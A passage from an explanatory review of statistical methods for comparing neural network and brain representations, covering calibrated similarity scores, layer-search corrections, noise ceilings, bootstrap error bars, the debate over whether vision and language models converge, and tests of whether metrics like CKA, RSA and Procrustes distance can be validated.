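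### What the calibrated score depends on

A stricter significance level α raises τ and lowers the calibrated score, so it makes sense to report p as well. Changing α between 0.01 and 0.10 didn't affect Gröger and colleagues' conclusions about vision and language models.

They recommend at least 200 shuffles. In their simulations, the critical value stabilized by about 50 shuffles, and the calibrated scores of unrelated data stabilized by 100 to 200. A researcher who runs many tests needs more shuffles, because p can't fall below 1/(K + 1), where K is the number of shuffles. With K = 200, the minimum p is about 0.005, which is too high to be significant after a Bonferroni correction (dividing the significance level by the number of tests) for more than ten tests. Extra shuffles take little computation for CKA, RSA and mutual kNN, since one can build the Gram matrix or neighbour lists once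 and relabel them. CCA and Procrustes distance need a new matrix decomposition for each shuffle.

The calibrated score also depends on the scale of the original one. Squaring every score leaves p unchanged, but in the example it turns 0.55 and 0.51 into 0.30 and 0.26, and the calibrated score drops from 0.08 to 0.06. Calibrated scores from different metrics therefore have the same zero point, but their sizes are not directly comparable. A calibrated score of zero means that the original score did not exceed the threshold, and the systems may still have something in common.

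Gröger and colleagues tested the method on unrelated noise with 128 to 4,096 stimuli and 128 to 2,048 units, including noise with more extreme values than a Gaussian produces. With 200 shuffles, the calibrated scores stayed at zero and the false-positive rate stayed at or below 5 percent. When they added a shared signal, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength. When they added increasing noise to a fixed signal, raw scores remained around 0.4 to 0.6 even after the signal was no longer detectable, while calibrated scores fell to nearly zero.

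### Searching for the best layers

Researchers often don't know which layer of one model should match which layer of another, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. Two models with 24 layers each offer 576 chances of a lucky match. If the null scores of all M pairs have the same average μ and fluctuate by about σ, with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{maximum}]\le\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

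for some constant C. This is an upper bound, and layers that resemble one another produce less inflation. If the scores were independent and Gaussian, the expected maximum would be about 1σ above average for two models of two layers each, and about 4σ for two models of 128 layers each.

How much this matters depends on σ. For mutual kNN with k = 10 and 1,024 stimuli, the chance average is 0.0098, and σ is about 0.001 if the neighbourhoods of different stimuli are independent. The best of 1,000 unrelated pairs would then score about 0.013, which is a third above the chance average but still too low to suggest strong similarity.

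Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum doesn't solve the problem, because a hundred independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 99 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. Gröger and colleagues instead calibrate the maximum itself. They shuffle the stimuli once, apply that order to every layer of the second model, recompute all the pairs and keep the highest score. Repeating this K times gives K maxima, which replace the null scores in the five steps.

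The shuffled order must be the same for every layer because the scores of neighbouring layers rise and fall together. Suppose all 24 layers of the second model are nearly identical. Searching them gives each layer of the first model roughly one chance of a lucky match, and using the same shuffle for every layer preserves this. Shuffling each layer separately would give 24 chances, so the null maxima would be too high and the test could miss real similarity.

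One test of the procedure used pairs of artificial models with 2 to 128 layers of independent noise and eight times as many units as stimuli. The highest raw CKA rose with the number of layers, and so did the highest score when each score was calibrated individually. When the maximum itself was calibrated, it stayed flat. Layers in real networks are not independent, so the inflation there should be milder. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* has since applied the procedure to several new scores without needing a separate correction for each.

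The test on the maximum score can lose sensitivity when layer pairs have different baselines. With 200 stimuli, a pair of layers whose participation ratios are both 20 has a null baseline of 0.09, while a pair with ratios of 100 has a baseline of 0.33. A score of 0.30 in the first pair would be well above chance for that pair but below what the second pair reaches with shuffled data, so the test would miss it. Debiased CKA avoids this because every pair has a baseline of zero. For other scores, one could subtract each pair's average shuffled score from its real and shuffled scores before taking the maximum.

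### Stimuli that are not interchangeable

The permutation test assumes that the stimuli are exchangeable, meaning that if the systems are unrelated, the real pairing is statistically no different from a shuffled one. Grouped stimuli violate this assumption. Suppose the 1,000 stimuli are 50 nearly identical frames from each of 20 videos, so there are effectively only 20 distinct stimuli. Two unrelated noisy systems with 100 units each would have a CKA of about 100/121, or 0.83. Shuffling individual frames breaks up the videos and gives an average CKA of about 0.02. The calibrated score would therefore be around 0.8, although the only thing the systems share is that each responds similarly to frames from the same video. Debiased CKA would be almost as misleading, because it leaves out only the comparison of each frame with itself.

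Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for data such as video frames. Shuffling whole videos, with their frames kept in order, tests whether the systems represent the same videos as similar. Shuffling frames only within each video tests whether the representations match at the level of frames. The same choice arises with sentences from one document or with brain responses recorded close together in time.

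Even without groups, the entries of an RDM depend on one another, because each stimulus contributes to n − 1 distances. A permutation test for RSA should therefore shuffle stimuli, moving each row together with its matching column, rather than shuffle individual distances. If the 4,186 distances among 92 stimuli were independent, the correlation between two unrelated RDMs would have a standard deviation of 0.015. But if each distance is mainly the sum of two stimulus amplitudes, as it nearly was in Leutenegger's unnormalised V1 data, the comparison is in effect between two lists of 92 numbers, and the standard deviation is about 0.10. A correlation of 0.10 would then be only about one standard deviation above zero, instead of more than six. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), which compares monkey visual neurons with image and language models, permutes labels to build its null distribution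 and reports the null's 95th percentile beside each observed correlation.

### Why most comparisons pass

A significant result shows only that two systems are at least slightly related. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, call the test against chance "a low bar" because physically similar stimuli tend to evoke similar patterns in almost any representation. They warn against treating a significant result as support for the particular model tested. Gröger and colleagues found significant scores for all 204 pairs of vision and language models they examined, most with the lowest p-value possible with 500 shuffles.

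Restricting the shuffle to control for a confound may not help much. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) compares how different encoders represent words. It shuffles labels only among words of equal length, so that length alone can't produce a significant result. Every comparison still scored higher than all 1,000 of its shuffles, including comparisons with an untrained network. That network has learned no word meanings, so a significant result on this test can't be evidence of learned meaning.

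One simulation seems to point the other way. When Gröger and colleagues fed the same Gaussian inputs to unrelated random networks, calibrated CKA stayed at zero. I.i.d. noise is a poor stand-in for pictures or sentences, however. Counting terms as before, two random linear networks with d units each have a true CKA of about

$$\frac{d}{d+\gamma+1}$$

where γ is now the participation ratio of the inputs. With 1,024 units, this is 0.09 if γ is 10,000 but 0.95 if γ is 50. The more the inputs vary along a few dominant directions, the more similar the random networks become. Natural images and text do have such directions, which fits the similarity that Tang and colleagues found between untrained language models.

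### Harder baselines

A more informative baseline keeps whatever similarity one wants to rule out as an explanation.

| Baseline | Explanation that a higher score counts against |
|---|---|
| Shuffle all stimuli | a chance pairing |
| Shuffle within categories | agreement about the categories alone |
| Same architecture with random weights | architecture and similarity of the inputs |
| Simple statistics, such as luminance or word length | those statistics alone |

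The earlier hypothetical systems scored 0.92 because they agreed about ten categories but nothing within them. That score would look well above chance in an ordinary shuffle test, but shuffling only within categories would leave it at about 0.92, showing that the individual pictures contribute nothing to it.

An untrained network is a useful baseline when the claim is about learning. It should have the same architecture, layers and preprocessing as the trained one, and preferably be tested with several random starts. Its score can replace τ in the rescaling formula. Tang and colleagues' language models had an average debiased CKA of 0.69 after training and 0.46 with random weights, so the rescaled score is (0.69 − 0.46)/(1 − 0.46), or about 0.43. This means training closed about 43% of the gap between the untrained score and perfect similarity, but the calculation doesn't provide a p-value.

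Simple statistics can be hard to beat. A luminance-and-contrast baseline outperformed both of Leutenegger's networks at V1. Such statistics are also easier to interpret than an untrained network, which preserves an unknown mixture of input features.

### How high could the score go?

A score of 0.4 may be excellent if noise prevents any model from scoring above 0.5. For RSA, Schütt and colleagues estimate this noise ceiling from the differences between subjects. The upper bound is the average correlation between each subject's RDM and the single RDM that best fits all the subjects, which for Pearson correlation is the mean of their standardised RDMs. It overestimates the ceiling because the mean includes each subject's own noise. The lower bound compares each subject's RDM with the mean of the others, and underestimates the ceiling because that mean is noisy. *Recurrence affects the geometry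 of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* calculates both bounds separately for each brain region in fMRI and each time point in EEG.

The width of the gap depends on the number of subjects. Suppose the subjects share one true RDM and differ only by independent noise, and any two measured RDMs correlate at 0.25. A perfect model would then correlate at √0.25 = 0.50 with each subject's measured RDM.

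| Subjects | Lower bound | Perfect model | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

With five subjects, a model that scores 0.40 is above the lower bound, although a perfect model would score much higher. A model that reaches the ceiling can't be rejected using these data, and noisier data make the ceiling easier to reach.

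The ceiling can also be too high. If every subject saw the conditions in the same order, the false structure that Cai and colleagues described would recur in every subject's RDM. This would raise the agreement between subjects, and therefore the ceiling, so a good model of the stimuli would appear incomplete.

Repeated measurements of one subject give a different ceiling, which excludes noise but keeps that subject's peculiarities, so a model meant to describe people in general can't be expected to reach it. For artificial networks, which are usually noiseless, a natural reference is the score between networks of the same type trained from different random starts. The scores between the two monkeys in Chun and colleagues' study served as a similar reference. These references are not strict limits, since a model could in principle resemble one animal more closely than a second animal does.

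### Error bars for new subjects and new stimuli

A bootstrap estimates how much a score would change if the experiment were repeated, which a permutation test does not do. It draws new samples, with replacement, from the data already collected. The conclusions that the error bars can support depend on what the researcher resamples.

| Resampled | The result generalises to |
|---|---|
| Repeated measurements only | the same subjects and stimuli, measured again |
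| Subjects | new subjects, the same stimuli |
| Stimuli | the same subjects, new stimuli of the same kind |
| Subjects and stimuli | new subjects and new stimuli of the same kind |

Not every study needs the last row. Schütt and colleagues give the example of a finger-movement study that included all five fingers, so there were no others to generalise to. But two macaques are too few to support a claim about macaques in general, however many images they see. For networks, training runs from different random starts can take the place of subjects.

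Many analyses account only for variation between subjects. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes a signed-rank test on the RDM correlations of individual subjects, which treats the stimuli as fixed. Schütt and colleagues simulated what happens when a researcher uses such tests to generalise to new stimuli. Two models fitted a pool of 1,000 conditions equally well, and each simulated experiment used a smaller random set. Tests that accounted only for subjects had far too many false positives, reaching 60 percent at 40 subjects. Adding subjects made the problem worse because it shrank the error bar while everyone still saw the same stimuli, which may happen to favour one model.

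Tests across subjects also assume that unrelated systems score zero on average. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* builds its null distribution by randomly flipping the sign of each participant's result, which is reasonable for RSA correlations. Ordinary CKA is never negative, so with enough participants the same test would find statistically significant similarity even in noise.

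When stimuli are resampled, some appear more than once in each new sample. The distance between two copies is zero in both systems, which makes the systems look more alike, so Schütt and colleagues leave those pairs out. CKA needs the same precaution. A resample of n stimuli contains on average n − 1 ordered pairs of copies, about as many as the Gram matrix has diagonal entries. For unrelated Gaussian systems with d units each, keeping these pairs would raise debiased CKA to about d/(d + n), almost exactly the bias that debiasing had removed.

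Resampling subjects and stimuli together has a less obvious flaw. The variance of a score has one part due to subjects, one due to stimuli, and one due to measurement noise and the interaction between the two. The simple two-way bootstrap counts the last part three times. The correction by Schütt and colleagues combines it with the two one-way bootstraps:

$$\hat\sigma^2=2\big(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{subjects}}+\hat\sigma^2_{\text{stimuli}}\big)-\hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}$$

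If the three parts are 1, 4 and 2, the true variance is 7. The one-way bootstraps each include the noise, so they give 1 + 2 = 3 and 4 + 2 = 6. The two-way bootstrap counts the noise three times and gives 1 + 4 + 3 × 2 = 11. The corrected estimate is 2 × (3 + 6) − 11 = 7. In simulations and mouse recordings, the corrected error bars were much closer to the true variation than the uncorrected ones, which were too wide.

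The estimates were accurate with at least 20 subjects and 40 stimuli. With fewer subjects, the plain bootstrap made the error bars too narrow, and Schütt and colleagues suggest a t-test instead if the stimuli are fixed. With fewer stimuli, the error bars were too wide, which is safer than too narrow.

To compare how well two models fit a brain region, researchers should use a confidence interval for the difference between the models' scores, with both scores calculated on the same resamples. An unusually easy set of pictures may raise both scores, so the two models' separate intervals can be wide and overlap even when the difference between the scores is consistent.

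## Are large vision and language models converging once these errors are corrected?

Since 2024, researchers have applied several of these corrections to a well-known claim about large AI models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes that networks trained on different data, with different objectives and even in different modalities, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and text would be like those shadows, since both reflect the same world. If the hypothesis is right, text should help to train vision models, and images should help to train language models.

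### The hypothesis and its evidence

Huh and colleagues support the hypothesis with a proof about an idealised world. The world is a series of events, and each modality records every event in its own form, so each event has exactly one image and one caption. A contrastive learner is a model that learns to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. Under mild conditions, the best such learner has a representation f with

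$$\langle f(x_a),f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(x_a\mid x_b)}{P(x_a)}+c$$

The fraction compares how often a occurs near b with how often a occurs at all. Images and captions correspond one to one, so these probabilities are the same in both modalities, and both learners end up with the same inner products up to the constant c. Centring removes the constant, so linear CKA between their representations would be 1.

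The evidence from real models is more modest. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia (the WIT data set) to vision models and their captions to language models, then computed mutual kNN with k = 10. For each pair of models, they kept the highest score across all pairs of layers. Language models that predicted text better were more similar to vision models, and better vision models were more similar to language models. But the scores only reached about 0.16, which means that on average fewer than two of a stimulus's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models, compared with 0.1 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

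They also acknowledged that real images and captions don't correspond one to one, since a caption can't fully convey a solar eclipse and a picture can't easily convey a belief in free speech. They expected the amount of information shared by an image and its caption to limit the agreement, and in a preliminary test more detailed captions did raise it.

### What calibration removes

More capable models tend to be wider, which raises the chance baseline, and deeper, which gives more layers to search for the best match. Similarity scores could therefore rise with capability without any convergence. Gröger and colleagues tested this with 12 language models and 17 vision models, 204 pairs in all. The ratio of units to stimuli ranged from 0.19 to 8. They calibrated each pair's best-layer score against shuffled pairings and then correlated the scores with the language models' capability.

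| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 10 | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They concluded that models are converging on which stimuli are neighbours but found little evidence that they are converging on the overall geometry. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It follows from the Platonic one, since models with the same geometry must have the same neighbours. Video and language models gave a similar result when the video models were large enough.

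The contrast between the scores comes partly from how they are defined. The chance level of mutual kNN is k/(n − 1) for every pair of models, so calibration subtracts nearly the same amount from each score and can hardly change how the pairs rank. The result still rules out chance overlap and layer search as the source of the trend in mutual kNN.

Gröger and colleagues also argue that short distances don't match across models, since CKA with a narrow RBF kernel showed no alignment after calibration. This evidence is weaker because their 1,024 pairs may be too few for such a kernel, which needed 30,000 images in the study by Ciernik and colleagues.

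Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer a reason why models might share neighbours without sharing distances. They write a model's representation of a stimulus as

$$f(X)=A\,\big(Z(X)\odot M(X)\big)+\eta$$

Z(X) lists which attributes the stimulus has, such as "animal" or "striped", and is the same for every model. M(X) gives the strength of each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The columns of A are the attributes' directions, and η is noise. If the directions are nearly orthogonal and the noise is small, two stimuli that share many attributes are close together in every model, but their exact distance depends on the strengths, which vary between models. The same reasoning suggests a limit on shared neighbours, because two stimuli with identical attributes differ only in strengths and noise, so which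 of them is closer to a third can differ between models.

Bangachev and colleagues also dispute the explanation that wide models score highly on CKA because their patterns become nearly orthogonal, as random patterns do. In the 30 models they examined, the embeddings didn't get closer to orthogonal as width increased. This finding matters for theories of the width effect but not much for the calibration, which shuffles the models' real activations and doesn't assume that units are independent.

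### The remaining 0.45

A correlation of 0.45 leaves open whether some convergence in CKA survives, because the 204 pairs contain only 12 language models. If we treat these as 12 independent points, the 95 percent interval runs from −0.17 to 0.81, which is compatible with no trend and with a strong one. The models come from just three families, so even 12 overstates the number of independent points.

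The calibration can also weaken a real trend, because one layer with a high chance baseline raises the critical value for the whole search. Suppose the best pair of layers scores 0.50 for a small language model and 0.55 for a large one, but the critical values are 0.20 and 0.35. The calibrated scores are then 0.38 and 0.31, so the large model looks less aligned because of a layer outside its best-matching pair.

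In *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), Dai Shi, Andi Han and colleagues measured how the best-layer CKA changed with model size within four families of language models. They expressed the trends as rank correlations averaged over vision models.

| Language models | Trend in raw CKA | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, 0.56 to 7.1 billion parameters | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1, 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
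| OpenLLaMA, 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, the critical value closely followed the largest chance baseline among the layers. Calibration preserved the trend in Pythia, where raw CKA grew about four times as fast as the critical value, but removed or reversed it in the other three. Gröger and colleagues used the families in the first three rows, so their 0.45 pools families that behave quite differently. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each here, too few for any trend to be statistically significant.

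The search over layers can't be the whole explanation. Shi and colleagues predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would keep its sign if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but it still reversed, to −0.88. In a cleaner test that fixed the layer in advance, the calibrated CKA trend kept its sign in all four families at both the middle and last layers. Shi and colleagues conclude that convergence of the global geometry is still an open question. I think that is a fair reading of these numbers only if one adds that the trend also depends on preprocessing.

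Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations and scaled each pattern to unit length. With this preprocessing, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mutual kNN, after subtracting the average shuffled score. Without the clipping, they were −1.00 and −0.92, so the larger models looked less aligned on both scores. The neighbour evidence therefore also depends on the choice of preprocessing, probably because a few units with huge activations dominate the comparison in language models.

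### Ten neighbours among fifteen million

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues question the neighbour evidence. They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. With k = 10, agreement between a vision model (DINOv2) and a language model (OpenLLaMA) fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. When they set k to one percent of the collection's size, agreement stayed stable.

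The 15 million items came from a different data set, LAION, but agreement also dropped sharply within the Wikipedia data as the collection grew to a million items. Choosing the best layers again at each size didn't prevent the drop, and neither did replacing the captions with descriptions of about 500 words. Video and audio models showed the same pattern when compared with a language model.

Scores were much more stable for pairs of models within one modality. With k = 1 and up to a million Wikipedia items, two OpenLLaMA models stayed between 0.59 and 0.62, and two DINOv2 models between 0.35 and 0.45. Models from the same family are an easy comparison, but scores for DINOv2 and CLIP, which were trained differently, were also far more stable than those for the vision and language pair.

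The two groups disagree partly because they use "local" differently. Gröger and colleagues call a score local if it depends only on each stimulus's nearest neighbours. Koepke and colleagues use local agreement to mean agreement about stimuli that are actually close together. Ten neighbours among 1,024 stimuli are about the nearest one percent, which would be 10,000 stimuli in a collection of a million. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour may be any other car, because there is nothing closer. In a large one, its nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it may be a caption about the same make.

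A calculation shows how coarse agreement produces these results. Suppose two models agree perfectly about 50 equally common categories but arrange the pictures within each category in unrelated ways. If a category has m pictures, one model's k nearest neighbours of a picture are effectively a random draw from the other m − 1 with respect to the second model's, so the expected fraction of shared neighbours is k/(m − 1) for k ≤ m − 1.

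| Pictures | Overlap with k = 10 | Overlap with k = n/100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.50 |

The models are the same in every row, so we would expect a stable score at one percent if their representations shared only category structure.

Whether more capable language models agree more with vision models also depends on k, the number of nearest neighbours compared. Among a million items, more capable language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2 when k was 10, but they still did when k was 10,000.

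Adding pictures can also raise agreement if it gives each picture others that closely resemble it. On ImageNet, pairs of vision models scored between 0.48 and 0.68 with one picture per class, and between 0.73 and 0.82 with twenty, because each picture's ten nearest neighbors in every model then came from its own class. If those ten were chosen at random from the other 19 pictures in the class, the expected score would be 10/19, or about 0.53. A mutual kNN score is hard to interpret without knowing k, the number of stimuli and how many similar stimuli each one has.

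### Several captions for one picture

These tests pair each image with one caption, but an image can have many captions and a caption can fit many images. Koepke and colleagues used a data set with 11 machine-written captions for each photograph and 12 generated images for each text prompt. Agreement fell when they added captions or images while keeping the other modality fixed, even with k set to one percent of the collection.

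The metric causes at least part of the drop in score. If each prompt has 12 images, an image's ten nearest neighbours may all be images of the same prompt, while the prompt's ten nearest neighbours are other prompts. The overlap would then be zero even if the two models arranged the prompts identically. Koepke and colleagues tried counting any item from the same source as a match, but the score still fell. It became stable only when they merged the duplicates and replaced the fixed number of neighbours with a fixed radius around each query. They treat the result as a limitation of mutual kNN, and it shouldn't count as evidence that the models' representations differ.

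### Newer language models

The language models in the original study date from 2024 or earlier. Koepke and colleagues extended the comparison to 55 models, keeping the original 1,024 pairs and k = 10. They fitted a line relating benchmark performance to agreement with DINOv2 in the original models, then tested whether that line predicted the newer models' agreement.

The trend line did not predict newer models' agreement from their scores on four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. R² ranged from −0.58 to −1.75, so the line's squared errors were 1.6 to 2.75 times as large as those from guessing the newer models' average. Agreement had levelled off while benchmark scores kept rising. Leaving out models with additional training after pretraining did not improve the predictions. The trend partly continued on HellaSwag and Wikitext, two measures closer to text prediction, with R² of 0.30 and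 0.49.

The test itself could also explain why agreement levelled off. Wikipedia's captions are short, and Koepke and colleagues found that these captions lower agreement even between language models. RSA between language models from different families was 0.75 on these captions, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 for language models given detailed descriptions. The vision model was also held fixed, although agreement levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2. A fairer test of the prediction would use detailed captions and improve the vision and language models together.

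### Coarse and fine agreement on ImageNet

To find out what the modalities do share, Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet's validation photographs with captions written by Gemini, a multimodal model. They used the agreement between good vision models on the same photographs as a ceiling.

| Score between vision and language | Share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA, all photographs | 51–58% |
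| RSA, within each class | 77–85% |

CKA is high because it gives most weight to the largest distinctions, as in the earlier example with ten categories. Here, three principal components carried 80 percent of the weight. When Koepke and colleagues kept only those three, RSA between the modalities was 0.75, and it dropped to 0.55 as they added the rest. Adding the smaller components made each model agree better with its own full representation, so they weren't just noise.

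Agreement between the modalities rose with caption length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the ceiling, so missing detail in the captions doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. Koepke and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model represent fine structure but organise it differently.

The last row of the table fits this conclusion poorly. If the models differed most in fine structure, the gap should be largest within classes, but it is larger for all photographs together. With 1,000 classes, fewer than 0.1 percent of photograph pairs come from the same class, so the 51 to 58 percent mostly reflects distances between individual photographs from different classes. The drop in shared neighbours is stronger evidence that the models disagree at the finest level.

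### Two replies

In September 2026, Junwon You, Mihyun Jang and colleagues answered Gröger and colleagues in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*. They point out that mutual kNN is local and ignores the size of distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on it. To separate the effects of these two differences, they needed a global score that ignores the size of distances.

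They used the minimum spanning tree, which links all n stimuli by n − 1 edges with the smallest possible total length, and counted the edges that two models' trees have in common. On the same 204 pairs, this score also rose with model capacity after calibration, and its rank correlation with mutual kNN was 0.968. They then gave each shared neighbour or edge less credit if its length differed between the models:

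$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log D_X-\log D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

where the distances are first put on a common scale. With τ = 0.1, a mismatch of 10 percent leaves 39 percent of the credit. A stricter τ must lower the scores, so the more informative result is that the rise with capacity also flattened. They conclude that models converge on which stimuli are connected, both locally and globally, and much less on the distances.

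Shi and colleagues replied a month later that the spanning tree captures less global structure than it appears to. It always contains the link from each stimulus to its nearest neighbour. If that link were missing, adding it would close a loop containing a longer link from the same stimulus, and removing the longer one would shorten the tree. In their 136 pairs of vision and language models, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 percent of the links the two trees shared. The number of remaining shared links exceeded chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that it grows with model size.

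They also answered Koepke and colleagues with a theorem about mutual kNN. Take one stimulus and its k nearest neighbours in model A, and choose any cutoff distance in model B. Let X be the number of those neighbours that lie beyond the cutoff in B, and Y the number of other stimuli that lie within it. The number of neighbours that differ between the models always lies between X and Y. If the stimuli are independent draws and the distances vary continuously, there is a cutoff at which X and Y have the same expected value κ, and then

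$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\text{neighbours replaced}]-\kappa\,\big|\le\sqrt{\kappa/2}$$

The loss of agreement is roughly κ/k, the share of neighbours that cross the boundary. If k stays fixed as the collection grows, the boundary moves closer to the stimulus, so the score compares the models over shorter distances. At least part of the collapse is therefore an effect of scale.

The theorem doesn't determine how large that part is, or imply that agreement has to fall. Shi and colleagues measured the fall with k = 10 on nested sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs from COCO. The slopes come from plotting log overlap against the log of the number of photographs.

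| Pair | Slope | Share of the overlap left after a 64-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same language model, different random starts | −0.01 | 96% |
| Two vision models | −0.21 | 42% |
| Vision and language model | −0.57 | 9% |
| Chance | −1.00 | 2% |

The change of scale was the same for all these pairs, but those matching a vision model with a language model lost 91 percent of their agreement, compared with 58 percent for pairs of vision models and 4 percent for copies of one language model. The theorem explains why scores from collections of different sizes aren't comparable at a fixed k, but it doesn't restore the missing agreement at short distances. Shi and colleagues had planned to test whether the theorem could predict new scores, but they didn't run the test because none of their methods for estimating the crossings passed a preliminary check.

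### What each side can still claim

Among the models Huh and colleagues studied, more capable language models have broad neighbourhoods more similar to those of vision models, and this trend remains after calibration. There is much less support for the stronger claim that the models are approaching the same representation. Shi and colleagues tested whether vision and language models rank distances alike and differ only in how they stretch them. They predicted one model's squared distances from the other's, first with a straight line and then with an increasing curve of any shape. The curve explained at most about 0.1 percent more of the discrepancy, so the models differ in the order of the distances as well as their size.

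The results of Gröger and colleagues support the claim that raw CKA is poor evidence for convergence. They do not show that convergence is confined to neighbourhoods, because whether the CKA trend disappears depends on the model family and on how one chooses the layers. The study by You and colleagues shows that distances agree less than neighbours do, but its evidence for global convergence comes mostly from nearest neighbours.

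The best-supported negative result, from Koepke and colleagues, is that the vision and language models tested so far share little of their finest neighbourhood structure. A low score at one time doesn't show whether that structure is becoming more similar. Shi and colleagues suggest measuring how similarity changes with model size at several values of k/n, which would show whether larger models are more alike in their close neighbours or only in their broad groups.

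## Do the metrics agree, and can any of them be validated?

The dispute over vision and language models was partly about whether to trust CKA or mutual kNN. Nobody has an independent measurement of the true similarity to compare either score against. Researchers instead test metrics on representations whose similarity they think they know, or check whether the scores track differences in behaviour. Both approaches rely on assumptions about which differences should matter.

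### How much the metrics disagree

Some metrics are closer relatives than their names suggest. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* gives RSA and CKA as an example. If an RDM D holds squared Euclidean distances, centring its rows and columns gives

$$HDH=-2\bar K$$

so the cosine between two RDMs centred in this way is exactly linear CKA. Standard RSA leaves out the diagonal and subtracts one overall average instead. That looks like a minor change, but for the cats and vans it moves the score from 0.47 to −0.04.

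Soni and colleagues scored a collection of networks against brain data with several metrics. According to *Contravariance Theory*, their ridge regression scores correlated at 0.73 with RSA and 0.67 with CKA, while RSA and CKA correlated at 0.64. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, two metrics that correlate at 0.64 put about 28 percent of model pairs in opposite orders, and two that correlate at 0.73 do so for about 24 percent. A claim that one network resembles the brain more than another can therefore depend on the metric, and *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) notes that researchers often don't explain their choice of metric.

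### Random starts and deleted components

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt proposed judging a metric like a medical test. The metric should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and not to changes that don't (specificity).

To test specificity, they compared BERT language models that differed only in their random starting weights. PWCCA did badly, rating layer 7 of one model as less similar to layer 7 of the other than to any layer of its own network. CKA could distinguish the other model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the first model, and Procrustes distance could do so when the layers were four or five apart.

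To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, until the distance from the original exceeded the typical distance between models with different random starts. They also trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict a sentence's sentiment from the remaining components. Its accuracy was 80 percent before any deletion, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

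| Metric | Components deleted before the metric registered a change | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The metric that did best on each test failed the other. To resolve this conflict, Ding and colleagues measured function directly. They took the best-performing representation in a collection as a reference, then correlated the other representations' distances from it with their differences in accuracy. The table gives rank correlations for the language models.

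| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and layer | sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Random start and deleted components | sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random start of fine-tuning | HANS, a test that catches superficial rules | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Random starts of pretraining and fine-tuning | antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
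| Random starts of pretraining and fine-tuning | numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance was the most consistent metric, but the third row undermines the original specificity test. Models that differed only in the random start of fine-tuning ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent accuracy on HANS, and PWCCA tracked those differences best. Some of PWCCA's sensitivity to random starts, which had looked like a fault, reflected real differences in function.

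All three metrics failed in the last two rows, and CKA and Procrustes also failed on image classifiers tested with corrupted pictures. The metrics may have missed what mattered, but accuracy is also a crude measure of function. Two networks that each get 70 percent of images right can fail on different images, yet they count as functionally identical in this test because their accuracy is the same.

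### Six tests and no overall winner

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven data sets covering graphs, language and images. Two of its six tests compare similarity with differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. The other four check for similarities expected from how the researchers built the networks. For example, networks trained on correct labels should resemble one another more than they resemble networks trained on random labels, and neighbouring layers should be more alike than distant ones.

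Averaged over all six tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which like mutual kNN counts shared neighbours, did best for images. Procrustes distance always ranked in the top half, while RSA and SVCCA did not stand out.

The prediction test is the most relevant to claims about function. The table shows how well several measures tracked differences in output probabilities between networks that varied only in their random start, for one architecture and one data set of each kind.

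| Measure | Graphs | Language | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes distance, normalised | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Linear CKA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| RSA | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
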